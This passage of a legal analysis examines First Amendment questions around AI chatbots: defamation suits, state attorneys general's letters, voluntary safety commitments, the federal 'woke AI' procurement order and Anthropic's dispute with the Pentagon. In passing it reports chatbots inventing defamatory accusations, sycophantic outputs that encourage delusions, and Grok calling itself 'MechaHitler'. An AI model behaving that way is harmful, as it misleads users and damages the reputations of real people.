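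This theory would make the toll order much easier to defend. If output is not speech and readers have no right to receive it, a court would normally apply rational-basis review, and a wish to increase public confidence in the tolls might be enough to uphold the order.

The developer may still have one argument, based on *Wooley*. The sentence praising the tolls comes from human legislators who certainly intend to communicate, so the company could object to carrying it, whether or not the model's other output counts as speech. *Wooley* would not help much against a law that only forbade chatbots to call the tolls a failure, because that law would not make the company carry the state's message. That ban might survive under a strict intent requirement, which is a strong reason for courts to reject the requirement, at least where readers are concerned.

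### Protection is not immunity

Treating chatbot output as speech would not by itself prevent courts from holding its makers responsible for what it does, though the fear that it would accounts for much of the sympathy for Garcia's position. Newspapers have full First Amendment rights, and people still sue them successfully for defamation when false statements damage their reputations. The First Amendment changes what the plaintiff has to prove. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has had to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and the Court later extended this rule to other public figures. A private person generally has to show at least negligence.

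Courts are already applying these rules to chatbots. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, an accusation it had made up. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, two days before Conway's ruling. The judge found that Riehl had not believed the claim, partly because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that his reputation was damaged. The judge applied ordinary defamation law and did not rule that the chatbot was immune.

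Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further. He sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, and Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. He then sued Google, alleging that its AI had falsely accused him of sexual crimes. In July 2026 Google lost its attempt to end the case early, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but Google has not lost the case itself.

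A public figure who sues has to prove what the publisher knew. This is harder in Starbuck's suit against Google than in most suits against newspapers, because nobody at Google read the statement before the user did. Volokh has suggested that a company can no longer say it didn't know once someone has told it about a specific false claim and its model keeps repeating it. Starbuck says he complained to Google and it failed to fix the problem.

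FIRE argues against Conway that if a chatbot's output is not speech, the output cannot defame anyone, because defamation requires a false *statement*. Even if that is right, injured people could still have a remedy, because a state could let them sue under product liability instead. Developers might then be worse off, because *Sullivan* would no longer apply and a legislature could make them pay for every damaging error, even if they had been careful.

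The same distinction applies to Garcia's claims. If Conway had held that the output was speech, the claims about what the Daenerys character wrote would have had to overcome the cases on violent films and games. The claim about missing age checks might have survived as a claim about the app's design. The claim about characters that passed themselves off as licensed therapists might also have survived, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud and gives little protection to a business that misleads its customers.

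A developer can also defeat a lawsuit without relying on the First Amendment. A widow has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Neither argument depends on whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. She has replied that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the judge agrees with her, she will still have to prove that OpenAI owed her husband a duty of care and that its failure to meet that duty helped cause his death.

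## Letters and voluntary commitments: informal pressure on AI companies

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. Meanwhile, officials have been writing to AI companies about those answers and asking the companies to sign safety pledges. Because letters and pledges are not laws, they fall under the rule from *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* that officials may persuade but not threaten. Missouri's attorney general tested that rule in July 2025, when he wrote to four companies because he thought their chatbots had been unfair to President Trump.

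### The Missouri letters

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent formal demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after their chatbots answered a prompt to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In his press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey complained that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had ranked Trump last. He thought this ignored Trump's record, including moving the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. He did not say where Microsoft's Copilot had ranked Trump, though Microsoft also received a letter.

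Bailey wanted to know whether the companies coach their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently. He also demanded all their internal records on how they select or censor inputs, and documents explaining why the chatbots ranked Trump so low. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that these demands could cover almost everything a company has written about training a language model.

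He relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer-protection law that lets the attorney general investigate deceptive business practices. He argued that the companies advertise their chatbots as neutral, so a biased answer deceives customers. He also mentioned that the companies might lose a federal "safe harbor" for platforms that host other people's content, presumably Section 230.

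Little happened publicly after the letter. Missouri filed no lawsuit, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, and Bailey has since left office. FIRE thinks the letter "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its chatbot's answers, but offers no evidence that OpenAI revised them.

Bailey had also represented Missouri in *Murthy*. Kazaryan and Haek, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, quote the states' 2023 complaint, which accused Biden officials of pressuring platforms with "threats of adverse government action". They argue that Bailey was now attempting the same thing.

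### Did Bailey threaten the companies?

The wording of Bailey's letters counts against him. He made demands, accused the companies of producing propaganda, and promised to "aggressively push back" against censorship of "our President". The letters are much closer to Sheriff Dart's letter to Visa and Mastercard than to the New York official's polite request about a board game. Bailey never told anyone to change the ranking, which is the best point in his favour. But he told the companies that the ranking contradicted objective facts and might be illegal, so they could easily work out which answer he preferred.

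He also had power over the companies because, like Maria Vullo in New York, he could investigate and sue. He had less control over Section 230, which is a federal statute, though he could have argued in court that it doesn't cover text written by a company's own model. And he mentioned two bad consequences, a possible violation of state law and the loss of the safe harbor.

The companies' reaction is the weakest part of the case against him. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked them about the letters, and there is no public sign that any recipient changed its model. This lack of evidence would be a serious problem for a user who sued, because a user has to show that the pressure changed an answer. It would not defeat a lawsuit by one of the companies, because the test under *Vullo* is whether someone could reasonably understand the message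 as a threat.

The letters look coercive. Genevieve Lakier, whose reading of *Vullo* appears in an earlier section, told Platformer that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how chatbots rank the president.

### When consumer protection is a good answer

Bailey's defenders could correctly reply that a state may investigate a business that lies to its customers, including an AI company. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, lists four recent cases in which the agency pursued companies for misrepresenting how well their AI worked. If OpenAI advertised that its staff never give ChatGPT instructions about politicians, when in fact they did, Missouri could sue over the advertisement without having to judge ChatGPT's answers about Trump.

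Bailey accused the companies of claiming that their chatbots gather facts and serve them up "free from distortion or bias", which sounds more like his own wording than an advertisement. He would have needed to find a company that had promised something similar. A ranking of presidents by their record on antisemitism is an opinion, and although the embassy move is a good reason to rank Trump higher, it does not make a lower ranking false. Bailey also complained about answers on the dates of America's founding. A date can be factually wrong, but a mistake is not deception unless the company misled people about how reliable its chatbot was.

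The FTC has since proposed a similar theory for the whole country. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its model's outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons (FTC, 2026). According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the agency relies on AI companies' own marketing to show that they promise the best answer they can give. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer.

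The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that the proposal would lead to jawboning. They accept that ordinary deception law may apply if a company secretly designs its product to do something other than what it advertises. But the FTC concedes that the line between bias and accuracy "may be difficult to draw", and an investigation is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong. A developer might therefore change its model just to avoid an investigation.

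The groups also think the FTC will enforce the policy selectively. They note that the agency has never acted against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although xAI's chatbot Grok has called itself "MechaHitler" and brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Bailey did not write to xAI either. This is useful evidence of motive, since an official worried about distorted chatbots would probably have started with Grok. The groups also cite the $200 million contract the Pentagon gave xAI soon after the MechaHitler incident, but this example is weaker because Platformer listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as winning contracts with the same ceiling.

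### Is an investigation a threat?

Bailey could also have replied that he had only asked for documents. An attorney general has to ask questions before he knows whether anyone broke the law, and *Vullo* did not stop New York from investigating illegal insurance. If every request for records counted as a threat, states could hardly enforce consumer law against any company that publishes content.

However, courts have found that investigations can themselves cause harm. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. It found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Musk's platform X. Techdirt reported that in 2026 a federal court called an FTC investigation of a transgender-health nonprofit a First Amendment violation. The FTC sued the nonprofit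 about a month later.

The reason for the investigation therefore matters a great deal. Officials usually deny that they are acting because of someone's opinions, so a plaintiff has to prove it with circumstantial evidence. Bailey made this easier by announcing that he was responding to how chatbots had ranked the president. He would have been in a much stronger position if he had started with customer complaints about a specific advertisement and asked only for records about that advertisement.

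### Letters about children and delusions

In August 2025, 44 other attorneys general wrote to leading AI developers about chatbots that have sexual or romantic conversations with children, warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." That December, a similar coalition complained to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. It wanted safety tests before release and outside audits, among other things, and gave the companies until January 2026 to commit. It also warned them that they might be breaking state law.

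These letters are at least as threatening as Bailey's. All the signatories can sue, they mentioned legal consequences, and the December group set a deadline. A good purpose does not excuse a threat. The Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books* lost even though it also wanted to protect young people.

The safety purpose can still matter, because it may affect whether the state could have acted directly. Lakier objected that Bailey was using his legal powers to suppress speech "the government has no power to suppress directly". But a state probably can forbid a company to let its chatbot have sexual conversations with a 12-year-old. An attorney general who warns that he will enforce a valid law of that kind is doing his job, and *Bantam Books* allows officials to help companies obey the law.

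Sycophancy is a harder case because it is legal to flatter an adult, or to agree with her that her neighbours are spying on her. If officials threatened a developer until its chatbot stopped agreeing with particular beliefs, they would be deciding which opinions the chatbot may support. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court treated Colorado's law as viewpoint discrimination even though the state said it was protecting patients. The attorneys general have a stronger legal position when they ask a company to test how often its model encourages suicide, because the company can run that test without adopting anyone's opinions.

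Officials should also consider how a company is likely to respond. In Rhode Island the distributor withdrew books from adults as well as children. A developer worried about 44 attorneys general might similarly make its model refuse to discuss sex or mental illness with anyone.

### The 2023 commitments

Voluntary commitments are usually friendlier than demand letters, since companies attend a ceremony and publicly welcome the agreement. In July 2023 President Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce a set of commitments on AI. According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), the companies agreed to conduct internal and external security testing, share information about risks, and invest in cybersecurity. They also promised to research harmful bias and develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated.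 O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The administration said openly that rules might follow. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order and said the administration would pursue legislation. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* described an administration moving "urgently on regulatory action". Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

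A president who proposes a law for a whole industry is not threatening to punish one company for its speech, even if a company might well have signed in the hope of milder rules. Most of the commitments also had little to do with speech. The government could probably require a developer to protect its servers from thieves, so asking it to do so voluntarily raises no serious First Amendment problem.

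The promise about bias comes closer to government pressure on a model's opinions. Researchers can measure whether a model rejects equally qualified job applicants because of their names, and a developer can fix that without changing the model's political opinions. But an official can also use "bias" to mean an opinion he dislikes. If the White House had threatened a developer with an antitrust case unless its model changed how it discussed racism, the commitment would have become coercion over viewpoint.

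A December 2024 staff report from the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, described the Biden administration's AI policy as an attempt to control the technology in order to suppress speech. The following March the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, demanded records from the 16 technology companies that had signed the voluntary commitments. He wanted to find out whether the administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in AI products.

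The committee's worry about bias and misinformation was reasonable, since officials can easily use either word to describe opinions they oppose. Its argument is much less convincing for security testing, because checking whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent does not favour any political view. Calling a policy "censorship" also does not show that an official threatened anyone, which a court would want to see.

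Jordan's inquiry also pressured the companies. Suing him would have been very hard because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work.

### The White House Accord

President Trump used the same method three years later. On 29 September 2026 he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

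- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

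On 3 December the White House announced dates for the AI companies' voluntary commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

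None of this is coercive on its face. The table lists some ways officials could turn either set of commitments into unlawful pressure on speech.

| Commitment | Mainly about | What would turn it into coercion over speech |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and sharing information (2023) | Security | A threat to punish a company for publishing results that embarrass the government |
| Research on harmful bias (2023) | Testing, but close to viewpoint | A threat that depends on which opinions the model expresses |
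| Controls on capabilities and alignment (2026) | Security | A penalty for a model whose political answers officials call "misaligned" |
| Outside auditor (2026) | Testing | A threat that makes a company choose an auditor for its politics |
| Board committee (2026) | Management | A threat that makes the board dismiss staff for their public views |

The word "alignment" is the most likely source of trouble. Engineers use it to ask whether a model follows its developer's instructions or tries to escape a test environment. A politician could also decide that a model which ranks Trump last is badly aligned. The Accord would then be a way to make Bailey's complaint with the president's authority.

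The First Amendment might not protect a company from threats about testing. Suppose the White House threatened to end a company's government work unless it hired an auditor. The company would feel coerced, and it could argue that no statute authorised the threat, but hiring an auditor is not speech. The company would have a better free-speech argument if officials made it publish the auditor's opinions, because that would be compelled speech.

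The officials behind the Accord have enough power to make a threat credible. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates, and he attended the December meeting. His agency also holds that consumer-protection law covers what a company's AI agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

The FTC might be able to enforce part of the Accord without threatening anyone. If a company announces that an independent auditor is checking its controls when there is no auditor, it has made the kind of specific, false claim that deception law covers. The FTC would be punishing the company for misleading people rather than for refusing to sign.

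### Who could sue, and why companies seldom do

A company that receives a threat has the strongest case, but a company that stayed out of an agreement might also have a case. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the six signatories of the Accord. If an official punished either company for publicly criticising the Accord, that company could sue for retaliation.

A user who blamed the Accord for a chatbot's refusal to answer a chemistry question would struggle to prove the connection, because developers have their own reasons to be careful. The same problem defeated the *Murthy* plaintiffs. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents involving their models before they signed the Accord. A user who objected to Bailey's letters could identify the official, the companies and the question, but would still have to show that an answer changed because of Bailey.

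Companies mostly prefer to keep the government happy. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that "the formal rule doesn't matter" if a company's political incentives are to appease officials. AI developers want a lot from Washington. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump used the September meeting to support the rapid expansion of data centres. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that AI companies were also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limits on AI development, though Ferguson doubted their sincerity. A company that wants help from the government has little reason to sue over a letter it can answer politely or ignore.

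A lawsuit could also force a company to hand over the records it wanted to protect. Douek pointed out that Bailey might have been hoping to find and publicise emails in which employees criticised conservatives. The publicity could hurt the company even if he lost in court.

FIRE's proposed SMART Act, another disclosure bill, would cover federal officials' contacts with chatbot companies about content moderation. It would not have covered Bailey, a state official, though FIRE wants similar state laws. Bailey published his letters himself anyway, and the publicity was part of the pressure.

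## The federal order against "woke AI": government as customer

The federal government buys AI for its own staff, whereas Missouri had not bought the chatbots that Andrew Bailey complained about. Customers normally get to specify what they want, and in July 2025 President Trump used the government's position as a customer to demand that the language models federal agencies buy be politically neutral. The First Amendment gives him a lot of room to do this, provided the demand is limited to what the government is paying for.

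### What the order requires

Under Executive Order 14319, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
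- Ideological neutrality: a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The order never defines "ideological", but it describes DEI at some length. Part of the description covers errors and unfair treatment, such as distorting facts about race or sex, or discriminating on those grounds. The rest covers ideas, including critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order complains that one model drew the Founding Fathers inaccurately, which is an error an engineer can check for. But Americans disagree about whether their institutions are systemically racist, and the order treats one side of that argument as dogma.

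A vendor may be able to comply without changing its model. Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for instance in its system prompt or specification. On that reading, a company could sell an agency a model that makes ideological judgments if users could easily find out what they were. If a vendor breaks the contract's neutrality terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

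### From the order to a contract clause

The budget office's director issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. He told agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. The guidance does not bind national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply it there too. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

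At a minimum, agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. One such test compares the model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. Agencies can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, which would include state governments such as Colorado's and foreign governments such as China's.

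Vought also told agencies to make the relevant terms "material" to payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a material false statement to get federal money can owe triple damages. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to exposing contractors to that risk over a standard as unclear as neutrality. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, thought the guidance was too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

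The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order because it left out the exception for judgments that users request or can see. It also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, a demand similar to the one at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

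In June, GSA dropped the ban on refusals but tightened the neutrality rule (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The new draft would require contractors to "ensure" neutrality rather than make commercial efforts towards it. It also listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, including its choice of training data.

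GSA received more than 75 comments on its AI clause. Many contractors resell or build on another company's model, and one industry coalition said they could not "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA removed most of the neutrality language from its final wording, released at the end of September. The replacement requires "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity (quoted in Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

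| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort the contractor owes | Commercial efforts | Must "ensure" compliance | Reasonable efforts |
| What the model must avoid | "Ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | "Ideological dogma", with no example | No general ban on ideological judgments |
| Government testing | Secret tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | Secret unless GSA penalises a contractor for bias | May still test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
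| Cost of removing a failed model | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set for each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or adopts a formal rule after another round of public comment. It covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and similar products, but not tools that a contractor uses only internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Trump's order still binds the agencies, so GSA could soften the requirement but not abolish it.

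### What the government may attach to its money

A law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would face a First Amendment problem under *Moody*. An agency that buys a neutral chatbot is in a different position because it is choosing a tool for its own work. Similarly, a health department that commissions a leaflet on vaccines can reject a draft that argues against them, and the writer can still publish the draft elsewhere.

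The government could still abuse this freedom. It does not have to offer student loans, but it may not offer them only to students who promise never to criticise the president. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine bars it from using a benefit to get people to give up rights that it could not take away directly. Such a condition is hard to distinguish from an ordinary description of what the money is for, but two Supreme Court cases about grants show roughly where the difference lies.

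In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the government funded family-planning clinics on the condition that staff in the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. Doctors and clinics sued. The Court upheld the condition by five votes to four, reasoning that the government had defined the service it wanted to fund and did not have to fund the alternative. The condition applied only to the funded project, so the organisation running it could still provide abortions and campaign for abortion rights with other money if it kept that work physically and financially separate. The dissenters thought the government was plainly suppressing one viewpoint.

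*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned federal grants for fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress barred recipients from spending the money on promoting prostitution, and nobody challenged that ban in the Supreme Court. But Congress also required recipients to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, which some feared would make it harder to work with the prostitutes they were trying to protect from infection. The Court struck down this requirement 6–2, because a group cannot profess a belief while spending federal money and then drop it when spending its own.

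The government had suggested that a group could express a different view through an affiliate. Chief Justice Roberts replied that a clearly separate affiliate would not let the group speak for itself, while a closely linked one would make it look hypocritical. He admitted that the line is hard to draw, because the government can always try to redefine its programme to include the condition.

### Two versions of one demand

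Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to help its staff draft letters. It asks the vendor for a separate government version with an added instruction to describe the main positions on contested political questions without recommending one. This should be lawful under *Rust*, because the vendor's other customers keep the ordinary version. Vought's guidance mentions tools that let customers add their own instructions to a model's standard ones.

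A one-sided instruction, such as never to mention systemic racism, would probably be lawful too if only agency staff used the chatbot, for official work. The condition the Court upheld in *Rust* was also one-sided. The agency would have a weaker case if it gave the chatbot to the public for writing appeals against its decisions. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down Congress's ban on federally funded lawyers challenging welfare laws for poor clients, partly because those lawyers spoke for their clients and not for the government.

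Now suppose the agency will sign the contract only if the vendor retrains the model it sells to everyone, so that the model stops describing systemic racism as real. A student with her own subscription would then get a different answer because of a federal contract. This condition is much closer to the one in *Alliance for Open Society*, since the agency would be using its contract to control what the vendor says to other customers.

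The vendor would first have to show that retraining the model deprived someone of a First Amendment right. It could point to a written specification that covers the disputed topic or, as Character Technologies did, rely on its users' right to receive the model's answers.

Neither the order nor the final clause expressly requires a vendor to change what it sells to other customers. But both apply to how a developer builds a model, and developers often train one expensive base model for every market. GSA stated in March that its ban on refusals would not require retraining, but it gave no such assurance about neutrality. If a model's training causes it to fail a neutrality test and an added instruction doesn't fix the problem, the vendor may have to choose between maintaining a separate model for the government and changing the one it sells to everyone.

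The government can reply that this is the vendor's business decision. If a carmaker adds a safety feature to all its cars because the army insists on it, that doesn't mean the army has regulated private drivers. The clinics in *Rust* also had to pay to keep their abortion work separate, so the expense of a second version probably doesn't by itself make a condition unconstitutional.

*FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) helps the vendor more. The Court struck down a law that barred public broadcasters from airing editorials if they took certain federal grants. Under that law, a station that got only 1 per cent of its income from the grants could not air editorials even with private money. The test for AI should therefore be whether the agency would accept a version made only for the government. If it would, the vendor can keep its other products as they are. If the agency rejects every version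 because it dislikes how the vendor trained the shared base model, the vendor is in much the same position as the broadcaster.

The June draft came closer to that second situation because it listed training data and fine-tuning among the ways a developer could break the rule. The phrase "reasonable efforts" in the final clause gives a vendor a decent argument that it doesn't have to rebuild a commercial model for one customer.

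### Who decides what is neutral

The administration's basic case is sensible. Civil servants use these tools for public work, and a model that changes historical facts to make a political point is a bad tool. The order also covers only government purchasing and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private marketplace. That reassurance looks weaker since the FTC's July 2026 proposal on ideological distortion, which would apply to the private market.

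Critics mostly object to letting officials decide what counts as ideology. The Business Software Alliance argues that engineers cannot turn "neutral" and "nonpartisan" into reliable technical measures, especially when the government keeps its tests secret. The law firm Baker Botts noted that the March draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. It warned that officials might treat companies' tests for demographic bias as ideology. The order partly addresses this concern by condemning discrimination by race or sex, but it also lists "unconscious bias" among the suspect concepts.

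In August 2026 EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the neutrality requirements altogether. Most of the requirements have now gone, but the power to test for "unsolicited ideological content" remains. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that she wants the government to test models for bias, but worries that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the model's maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political misuse than the drafts did, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

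The critics are right that the order contains a viewpoint test. The concepts it names all come from one side of a political dispute. But under *Rust*, this objection alone is unlikely to defeat a requirement for the government's own tools.

The greater risk is that officials use the contract to punish a vendor for something outside it. The final clause lets the government suspend a model "at any time". Suppose an agency suspended a vendor's model a week after the vendor's consumer chatbot ranked Trump last among recent presidents. The agency could blame a failed test for ideological content, and the vendor would have to prove that the test was a pretext.

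Public tests would make that easier to judge. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to use publicly documented evaluations and to give vendors advance notice. If an agency published its pairs of political prompts and its scoring rules, a vendor could test its model before bidding, and a judge could check whether the agency had held every company's model to the same standard.

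## Anthropic v. Department of War: contract dispute or punishment for speech?

A government agency that dislikes a vendor's terms can buy from someone else, but it may not use its contracts to punish the vendor for criticising the agency. In early 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon wanted and publicly criticised the Pentagon's position, making some of that criticism in the same statement as the refusal. The Trump administration then barred the company from government work. In August a trial judge in San Francisco ruled that this was punishment for speech. A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon had been reacting to the refusal.

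### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using the company's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

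National security users had their own version of Claude, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's usage policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the weapon. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce the two bans, so it relied entirely on the contract.

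In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, that he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

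Meanwhile both sides argued in public. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI weapons and surveillance in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.
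- **26 February:** Amodei refused in a public statement, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.
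- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation. Anthropic received the letter the next day.

A supply chain risk here means a supplier that might compromise military systems, for instance by hiding malicious code in them. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. A company can challenge a designation under one, a 2011 procurement law, in an ordinary trial court, but only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's measures, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's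 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to spare one company a financial loss by managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

### How Lin found retaliation

Lin gave judgment on 27 August, mostly for Anthropic. She did so without a trial because she found that the important facts were not in dispute. To prove retaliation in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a plaintiff has to show three things:

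- It engaged in activity that the First Amendment protects.
- The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
- The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

The government then loses unless it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway. Showing that it *could* have done so isn't enough, because officials who want to punish a critic can usually find some lawful reason.

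Lin rejected the government's argument that the case involved only a negotiation over contract terms and no speech. The Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2018), a case about public-sector unions, that contract talks with the government can raise matters of great public concern, and in *Vullo* it rejected the idea that officials avoid the First Amendment by targeting a group's business relationships. Lin held that Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it told the Pentagon and the public where it thought the limits on military AI should be. The government did not dispute that its response would discourage others from speaking.

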